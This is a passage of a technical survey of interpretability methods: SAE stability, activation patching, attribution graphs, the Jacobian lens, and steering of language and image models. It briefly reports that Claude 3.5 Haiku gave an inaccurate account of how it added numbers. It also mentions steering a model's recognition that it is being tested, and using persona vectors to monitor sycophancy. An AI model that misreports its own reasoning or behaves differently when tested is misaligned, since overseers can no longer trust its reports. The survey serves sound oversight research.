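When researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features match. Barez and colleagues report that common, clear features tend to be stable and that rare ones vary most. This is a problem for failure prediction, since a rare feature may be the one a safety auditor is looking for.

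Every SAE leaves out part of the activation. Shabalin and colleagues say that SAEs typically leave 10% to 50% of the variance unexplained. The missing part may be noise, or it may contain a concept that affects the output. Researchers test this by replacing the activation with its reconstruction while the generator runs and measuring how much worse the output becomes. The average loss can be small even when the loss on a few unusual inputs is large.

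### Whether there is one right dictionary

The disagreement between seeds raises the question of whether a generator has a definite set of concepts for an SAE to find. In the earlier example, $d_3$ at strength 2 reconstructs (1.2, 1.6) exactly, but so do $d_1$ at 1.2 and $d_2$ at 1.6 together. An SAE picks the first answer because it uses fewer features, but the activation alone doesn't show whether the generator also used $d_3$. Classical theory guarantees a unique answer when the feature vectors are close to perpendicular, but those in a large language model are unlikely to be.

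Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's features as one valid approximation and test the ones that matter. Removing a feature should remove its concept from the output, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither change should affect much else. A probe may be more reliable for a concept known in advance. Some researchers instead fine-tune a language model together with its SAE while keeping the feature vectors perpendicular, which makes the decomposition unique but alters the model under study.

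Kong and colleagues reply with a theoretical argument based on causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest of those that explain the data. They treat an image as a hierarchy in which parts combine into wholes. For example, wheels and doors in a suitable arrangement produce a car. They ask when two models that produce the same distribution of images must contain the same concepts. The concepts count as the same if each concept $\hat Z_i$ in one model is an invertible function of exactly one concept in the other, $\hat Z_i = h_i(Z_{\pi(i)})$, where $\pi$ reorders the concepts.

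The proof needs four conditions. The image must contain all the information about the concepts, and the probability densities must be smooth. A change in a whole must affect its parts in sufficiently different ways. The fourth condition, minimality, is that for every part, some set of wholes has only that part in common. Suppose a car consists of wheels and doors, a bicycle of wheels and handlebars, and a house of doors and a roof. Cars and bicycles share only wheels, and cars and houses share only doors, so a model can separate wheels from doors. If wheels and doors appeared only in cars, it would learn them as a single concept. The learned model must also use no more connections between concepts than the true model. The proof first uses the text prompt to identify groups of the most abstract visual concepts. It then isolates single concepts where the groups overlap and repeats the process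 one level down.

This explains why sparsity could recover real concepts, but the theorem applies only loosely to an SAE. The theorem limits the number of connections between concepts, whereas an SAE limits the number of features active at once, which Kong and colleagues describe as an approximation. The theorem also refers to the true number of connections, which nobody knows. When they varied $k$ at step 500, too many active features gave a tangled graph, and too few gave a graph that could not account for the cat's face. A researcher still has to choose $k$ by judgement.

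In language models, SAEs trained from different seeds often learn different features, which is evidence against applying the theorem to ordinary SAEs. If the theorem's conditions held and training found the best solution, separate runs would learn the same features. Kong and colleagues' concept graphs for image generators look coherent, but different runs could produce different coherent graphs. Retraining the SAEs from new seeds and checking whether the same graphs return would test this directly.

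## Tracing how concepts combine into rules, and testing the trace

A generator combines features through rules, which a list of features doesn't show. In a rule, certain active features regularly activate others in later layers or at later tokens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a simple case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more probable. The Dallas features also raised the probability of "Austin" directly, as they would if the model had memorised the answer.

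Researchers find such dependences by changing an activation and measuring the result, or by calculating how much each feature contributed on an unchanged run.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes four steps. For the Dallas prompt, they are:

1. Run the model on the original prompt (the clean run) and save the activations.
2. Run it on an altered prompt that differs in one respect, such as "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and save those activations too.
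3. Run one of the prompts again, overwriting the activation of a chosen component $S$ with its value from the other run. Later layers then compute from the new value.
4. Measure how far the output moved.

The measure $M$ might be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", a logit being a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Barez and colleagues define the effect of $S$ on input $x$ as

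$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $\tilde h_S$ is the activation that the researcher puts in. Suppose $M$ is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −4 on the Oakland prompt. If putting the Oakland activation into the Dallas run lowers $M$ to 1, the effect is 3. If putting the Dallas activation into the Oakland run raises $M$ from −4 to 2, the patch has recovered 6 of the 8 units between the two prompts, or 75%.

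These two swaps test different things. Overwriting $S$ in the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs $S$. Restoring $S$ in the altered run tests whether $S$ carries enough information to bring the answer back, with the rest of the network still working. A stricter test of sufficiency replaces everything outside $S$, which we write as $\bar S$:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,M(S \text{ replaced})}{\mathbb{E}\,M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,M(\bar S \text{ replaced})}{\mathbb{E}\,M(\text{full model})}$$

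If a behaviour needs two components together, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, and if either can produce the behaviour alone, these values are reversed. A researcher who tests only necessity or only sufficiency will therefore miss one of these arrangements.

The altered prompt also limits which components patching can find. Components that respond to the word "capital" have nearly the same activations for Dallas and Oakland, so swapping those activations changes little, even though the model's output depends on them. Setting the activations to zero would reveal these components, but the activations may never be zero in normal use.

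Path patching applies the same swap to a single connection between two components. An automated method called ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, deleting every connection whose patch changes $M$ by less than a threshold. It needs a separate run for each connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, by multiplying each connection's change in activation by the gradient of $M$:

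$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{ij}}\,\big(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{altered}}\big)$$

The estimate can fail when the response is not linear. Suppose $M$ equals $h$ until $h = 1$ and then stays flat, and that $h$ is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the altered run. The real effect is 1, but the gradient at $h = 3$ is zero, so EAP estimates an effect of zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the two runs. The gradient is 1 for a third of the distance and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of 3 in $h$ gives the correct effect of 1.

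### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Patching whole attention heads and MLP blocks shows where a computation happens, but a block may handle thousands of concepts. A transcoder divides the computation into features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the computation itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

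$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts that the original answered wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. They fix the attention patterns at their values on that prompt and add error nodes, which supply whatever the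 transcoder missed. The error nodes guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

With attention fixed, the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is linear:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ sums the contributions of every direct route from the source's output vectors to the target's input vector. Suppose a Texas feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 1. A Dallas feature with strength 2 and weight 0.6 contributes 1.2, a feature for "state" contributes 0.3, and an error node contributes −0.1. The total is 1.4, so the Texas feature is active. Without the Dallas feature, the total would be 0.2 and the Texas feature would be inactive.

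An attribution graph contains all these contributions for one prompt, and even a short prompt can produce millions. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the share of behaviour it explains by about 20%. They then sort related features into groups by hand, because no automatic method they tried worked in every case.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed largely the same, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features made it answer "Sacramento". These changed answers are the best evidence for the graph. The agreement between the graph and the internal measurements is weaker evidence, because some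 of it follows from the patching method, which holds earlier MLP outputs fixed.

### How a rule generalises

Addition shows why a rule may need intermediate steps. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so for any numbers $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$,

$$f(x+y) + f(z+w) = f(x+w) + f(z+y)$$

where $f(x+y)$ is the feature's input on that addition problem. If the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed it too. The feature must therefore also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, and no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

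Haiku works around this with features that act like entries in a table. For 36+59, one feature is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. Other features estimate the sum at about 92, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 by the same reasoning predicts 92. The graph identified the right features but didn't fully predict the effect of changing them.

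The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one academic citation, Haiku had to supply the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence of a rule than success on addition problems alone. However, when they asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as taught in schools, rather than the method they had traced.

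### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

The attribution graph for "rabbit" showed that important features were already active at the line break before the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" seven words later. This is planning in the limited sense that a representation of the final word exists early and influences the words before it.

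The researchers tested this by changing the planned words or the rhyme at the line break, which strongly changed the probabilities for the last word. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each position in turn. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. If the feature simply made the model more likely to say "green", later positions should have worked too.

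The plan also influenced the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed "like" to a word that led towards "habit". When the team let the model rewrite the whole line after an intervention, the sentence structure changed to suit the new ending. The team also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line injected with "rabbit" ended in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents a meaning as well as a particular word.

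This shows that a planned word can control a line, but not that Haiku always plans. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without planning. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are a selection of those successes. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the interventions, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the result. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have jointly replicated and extended the attribution graph work.

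### Reading steps that the model does not write down

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented a study of which internal representations a model can put into words. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged the Jacobians from the residual stream at that layer to its final value:

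$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words that an activation tends to make the model output, at that position or a later one. An older tool, the logit lens, omits $J_\ell$ and treats an intermediate activation as if it were a final one, which works well only in late layers.

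On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model used it, the researchers exchanged it for "ant". Each word has a lens vector, so let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ hold the vectors for the two words. The patch finds their coordinates $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and swaps them:

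$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries. If the "spider" and "ant" vectors are perpendicular with length 1, and the activation's coordinates along them are 3 and 0.5, the patch subtracts 2.5 times the "spider" vector and adds 2.5 times the "ant" vector. The rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The main test used 50 factual prompts with an unspoken middle step. Swapping that step made the matching new answer rank first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. However, the vector for a middle step such as "spider" might already contain some of the answer, "8". To check this, the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer. The middle-step swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to have used the middle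 step before computing the answer.

In a further control, the researchers represented each middle step without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split this representation into the part that a few lens vectors could express and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the lens coordinates at their normal values. This is good evidence that the lens finds the part of the representation that matters for these answers.

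The method also supports the earlier result on rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

Other rules don't show up in the lens. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" on a Spanish passage, the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width while the lens showed no numbers at all. So an auditor can't conclude that a model is ignoring a concept just because the lens doesn't show it. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first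 third of the network.

### Predicting individual images

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) works out what an image diffusion model should compute under two constraints and compares the results with those of trained networks, image by image.

Their starting point is a puzzle. A diffusion model that removed noise perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Given a noisy image $x_t$, the best estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images $x^{(i)}$:

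$$\hat x_0 = \sum_i W_i\,x^{(i)}, \qquad W_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 1 and 3 from the noisy image. If the noise variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the nearer image gets a weight of 0.88. At a variance of 0.1 and the same distances, it gets 0.99995. Each step also moves the noisy image closer to the nearer training image, which raises that image's weight further, so the process ends in a copy of it.

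Convolutional networks can't carry out this calculation because their estimate for each pixel depends mainly on a small patch around it (locality) and they apply the same calculation at every position (translation symmetry). Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible estimate under both constraints. It has the same form, but it compares the patch around each pixel with every patch from every training image and averages the patches' central pixels. Different parts of a picture can then end up matching patches from different images, producing a mosaic that appears nowhere in the training data.

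The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the formula can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Without translation symmetry, the formula could use each patch only in its original position, and without locality it could produce only shifted copies of whole images.

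To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise. They fitted only the patch size, which shrinks as denoising proceeds. The table gives the median $r^2$ for two kinds of convolutional network, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
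| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The abstract gives 0.95 for CIFAR10, and the introduction gives 0.94. For the U-Net on faces, the formula without translation symmetry predicted best. A U-Net can use the whole image to determine a pixel's position, and eyes and mouths appear in similar places across these photographs.

Networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the theory's formula also produced these errors from the same noise. Late in denoising, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation that turns one region into a leg has no information about how many legs have formed elsewhere.

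The local theory works less well on networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image. On 100 images from a CIFAR10 network with attention layers, its median $r^2$ was 0.77. The memorising formula reached only 0.48 on the same images, so the local theory still explains something. But the network often turned the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object, and Kamb and Ganguli do not fully explain how attention does this. They tested only small, simple images, so excessive locality is at most a plausible explanation for extra fingers in images from modern text-to-image systems.

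### When contribution and cause differ

A feature can contribute to an output without the output depending on it. Suppose component A writes 5 units towards an answer, and a backup component B writes 5 units only if A is missing.

| Change | A writes | B writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Remove A | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Remove B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

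A's attribution is 5, and the effect of removing it is 0. Both figures are correct, because attribution measures what A contributed to this answer and ablation measures how the answer would change without A. Deleting the behaviour also requires finding B, which neither attribution nor removing one component at a time will reveal.

The measured effect of removing A also depends on the patching method. If everything downstream of A is recomputed, B compensates and the effect is 0. Ameisen and colleagues instead hold MLP outputs fixed within a chosen range of layers. If B is an MLP component in that range, it stays at 0 and the measured effect is 5. A report of an intervention should therefore state which parts of the network could respond to it.

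Attribution can also miss a real cause. An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it omits any feature that works by changing where the model attends. Lindsey and colleagues found a likely example when Haiku supplied the opposite of "small" in French. The features for "antonym" appeared to activate the features for "large" by redirecting attention heads, a link the graph could not show.

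### Testing an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on five dimensions, because a method can do well on one and badly on another.

| Dimension | What it tests | Example measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether scores match the measured effects of interventions | Correlation between attribution scores and patching effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers | Share of inputs on which patching has a meaningful effect |
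| Stability | Whether findings survive irrelevant changes | Agreement across random seeds and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Necessity and sufficiency scores |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation | Gain in accuracy when people predict the model's behaviour |

A test should begin with a written claim, such as "these 20 features make the model refuse requests about weapons". The researcher chooses the features, their labels and the patching strength using one set of prompts, then tests the claim on a new set. The new set should include paraphrases and unfamiliar topics, because a circuit found on one sentence template may depend on that template.

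The researcher next tests the explanation causally by removing the 20 features, then by keeping them and replacing everything else, and compares both results with those for random sets of 20 features. If removing the chosen features lowers refusals by 70% and removing random ones lowers them by 60%, the explanation adds little. Measuring specificity also requires control behaviours. If removing the features changes refusal by 6 units and each of two unrelated behaviours by 1, the specificity score is 6/(6 + 1 + 1), or 0.75. The researcher should run the same tests on a simple alternative, such as a probe or single neurons, to show whether the more elaborate method was worth the effort.

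Another control is to run the whole procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights. That network has learned nothing, so any readable features or high scores it produces come from the method or the data. A good result on the trained network is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the random network's result.

Patching can also push activations outside their normal range, where the model's response may not reflect its ordinary behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had to inject synonym features at six times their usual strength to make the model produce synonyms instead of antonyms. Activations copied from real inputs are less likely to cause this problem, although combining parts of two inputs can still create a state that the model never reaches on its own. A researcher can compare the length of the patched activation with normal ones, report results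 at several strengths, and add a random direction of the same length as a control. If the random direction disrupts the behaviour just as much, the experiment shows only that the model is sensitive to changes of that size.

A researcher can express the result of the reconstruction test for sparse autoencoders as a percentage. If the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the reconstruction and 5.0 with the activations removed, the reconstruction has recovered 2.7 of the 3.0 units, or 90%. Because the percentage is an average, Barez and colleagues also recommend examining the inputs that the explanation doesn't cover.

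The result depends on which part of the output the researcher measures. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model's computation, mostly in early layers, can reproduce the head of its output distribution (the most probable tokens). A circuit that reproduces the top answer may therefore reproduce the full distribution poorly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

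Stability requires repeating the analysis with new seeds and settings, which matters most for explanations built on sparse features, since these often change between training runs. For paraphrases, Barez and colleagues compare the variance of the patching effect with its average square:

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[s]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

If an intervention's effects on two paraphrases are 4 and 2, their variance is 1 and their average square is 10, so the score is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the effects are 3 and −3, the score is 0, because the intervention helps on one wording as much as it hurts on the other.

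The last test is whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Two groups forecast the model's behaviour on new inputs, and only one group sees the explanation. If the group with the explanation is right 80% of the time and the other 65%, the explanation improves accuracy by 15 percentage points. Without the second group, an explanation could get credit for predictions that people would have made correctly anyway.

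## Steering a generator while it runs

Activation patching changes an activation to test an explanation. Steering makes a similar change to control what a generator produces. At a chosen layer, a researcher adds a multiple of a concept's vector $v$ to the activation $h$, and the later layers compute from the result:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ weakens the concept. Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and $h = (2, 1)$. The projection of $h$ onto $v$ is 2. With $\alpha = 3$, the new activation is (3.8, 3.4) and its projection is 5. The projection always changes by $\alpha$, but the effect on the output is harder to predict because the later layers are nonlinear. The weights stay the same, so removing the addition restores the original model.

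### Choosing the vector and the place

The vector $v$ can be a difference of averages, the weights of a probe, or the decoder vector of a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A researcher can also learn $v$ by gradient descent, so that adding it makes the model more likely to write a set of example answers.

Some researchers clamp a feature, which means fixing its strength at a value $c$ instead of adding a constant amount. If the feature's current strength is $z_f$ and its decoder vector is $d_f$, clamping gives

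$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\,d_f$$

With $c = 200$, the edit adds $170\,d_f$ at a token where the feature has strength 30 and $200\,d_f$ at a token where it is inactive. The edit does not change the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

How well steering works also depends on the layer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering language models, tested each vector at two layers. On a scale from 0 to 2, differences of averages scored 0.297 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, and 0.178 at layer 20. The earlier layer was also better in the larger Gemma-2-9B.

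In a language model, steering every token sustains the effect through a long answer, while steering one token is more selective. In an image generator, steering can target particular positions in the picture and particular denoising steps.

### Finding the right strength

A steering vector that is too weak has no visible effect, and one that is too strong damages the text or image. The useful range differs between models and layers because their activations have different lengths. Researchers therefore set the strength relative to measured activations. Wu and colleagues multiply a steering factor by the concept's largest observed activation. Others use a fraction of the typical activation length, so a fraction of 0.2 adds a vector of length 20 at a layer where activations typically have length 100.

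To find the best value, a researcher generates answers at several strengths and scores both the effect and the quality. In AxBench, a language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. This invented example shows a sweep for one prompt:

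| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best strength here is 10, although 20 puts more of the concept into the answer. Wu and colleagues picked the strength on half of their instructions and reported the score on the other half, to avoid rewarding a lucky choice. Raising the strength lowered the instruction score for every method. The concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers but mostly kept rising in the later ones.

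### AxBench and sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contained it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary ones. They built the vectors from these answers, then steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. They compared steering with fine-tuning and with prompting, in which a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

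The table gives averages over both models and both layers. Detection scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
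| SAE feature with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen on the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting outscored the other methods by a wide margin, with about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, and its lead grew with model size. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close on the smaller model at layer 10 (0.633 against prompting's 0.698) but not on the larger one.

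Good detection did not produce good steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, perhaps because a probe gives little weight to noisy coordinates. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

The SAE result depends partly on the feature labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the public labels often describe particular tokens rather than broader ideas, so a low score may mean that a feature was mislabeled.

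In *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced labels written by a language model with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere. To measure this, they used a version of F1, a standard measure of agreement, that corrects for how common each tag is. If a feature is active in 40 of 50 posts tagged "baseball" and in 10 other posts, its ordinary F1 score is $2(40)/(2(40)+10+10) = 0.8$.

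They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and used a score from earlier work to drop features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. From the rest, they took the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They clamped each feature at strengths from 100 to 575 and chose the best strength for each pair. They present this as a change from using a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues also report choosing the factor separately for each concept. The way strength was chosen is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference.

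On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as AxBench's published LoRA result. They still scored below prompting, although the paper's title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Filtering features by their effect on the output improved scores only modestly, so most of the gain came from better matches between features and labels. Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same procedure.

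The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the public labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench. Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and tested how well SAE features could produce them, while Jørgensen and Hansen looked for SAE features with clear labels and found that these steer well. Their comparison with LoRA is indirect because it uses different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags, so LoRA might have too if they had tested it on them.

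Prompting is the better tool for simply getting a model to mention baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it is mainly useful in research, for checking whether a feature's label is right. Steering is still useful when a prompt cannot produce the change, or when a researcher needs to alter an internal state, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested.

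### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Chen and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on steering during reinforcement learning, reports that researchers have used these vectors to monitor changes in a model's personality and to intervene during or after training.

To monitor a trait, a researcher runs the model on a fixed set of prompts and projects its activations onto the vector. If the average projection rises from 1.0 to 2.5 after fine-tuning, and ordinary retraining moves it by only 0.2, the model has probably moved towards the trait. The evidence for reading traits seems stronger than for controlling them. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work on the Big Five personality traits in which linear directions worked well as probes but less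 well for steering.

A trait's vector can be used to suppress the trait in two ways. Steering at inference subtracts the vector while the finished model runs. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training examples would push the trait's projection up by 3. If the added vector already supplies 3, training does not need to change the weights in that direction, and the projection returns to normal when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies only 2, training may still change the weights to supply the remaining 1.

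*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested both methods on Llama and Qwen models. Fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. Steering the original models at inference brought traits below 6% with coherence above 89%, except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40% at the strongest setting. Steering at inference started from models that had not been fine-tuned on the trait, so these results do not establish that it is the better method. Each figure also comes from a single run.

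How well a trait vector works depends heavily on how researchers obtain it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared methods at the same coherence score of 80, so that no method could raise its trait score by making the text less coherent. Vectors computed as differences of average activations reached trait scores of 46.1 on Llama-3.2-3B, 49.8 on Llama-3.1-8B and 74.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. The best learned method, which imitates a prompt's effect on the activations, reached 91.8, 99.1 and 87.2 on the same models.

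Combining traits is difficult because their steering vectors can overlap. If two unit vectors have a dot product of 0.5, adding the first at strength 2 also raises the projection onto the second by 1. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found destructive interference between pairs of traits that could each be steered alone. For some traits, the standard procedure could not extract a working direction, though a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked.

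### Steering one region of an image

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) steers image generators with a single SAE feature found from a text query. For each feature, it collects the 64 image patches that activate the feature most strongly, all from different images. SigLIP 2, an image-text model, converts the patches into vectors, and their weighted average represents the feature. SigLIP 2 also converts the query into a vector. D-Scope then picks the feature whose average is closest to the query vector, without labelling any features in words.

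The query "red dress" may retrieve a feature for dresses instead of one for red. Contrastive retrieval avoids this by subtracting the vector for "dress" before searching. Suppose "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" is (1, 0), with a dress feature at (1, 0) and a red feature at (0, 1). The direct query scores the dress feature at 0.8 and the red one at 0.6. The difference, rescaled to length 1, is (−0.32, 0.95), so the search retrieves the red feature.

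A segmentation network then marks the object to be changed. D-Scope regenerates the image from the same prompt and noise, adding the feature's direction only inside that region:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

$M_p$ is 1 at positions inside the region and 0 elsewhere, $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at step $t$, $\hat u$ is the unit vector in the feature's direction, and $\rho$ is the strength. Xu and colleagues tried ten values of $\rho$ from 0.05 to 1.5 on 1,000 cases covering 100 changes, such as making a wooden chair metal. They tested 15 SAEs in each of three settings. SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt generate an image in one step, and SANA is the slower model that was SANA-Sprint's teacher.

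The gain in the next table is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the query. The dense reference is a steering vector computed from activations on an image of the desired result, which a user would not normally have. The last column counts the SAEs for which contrastive retrieval changed the rest of the picture less than direct retrieval did.

| Generator | Gain, direct | Gain, contrastive | Contrastive gain as share of dense reference | Less change outside |
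|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 0.0218 | 0.0306 | 79% | 8 of 15 |
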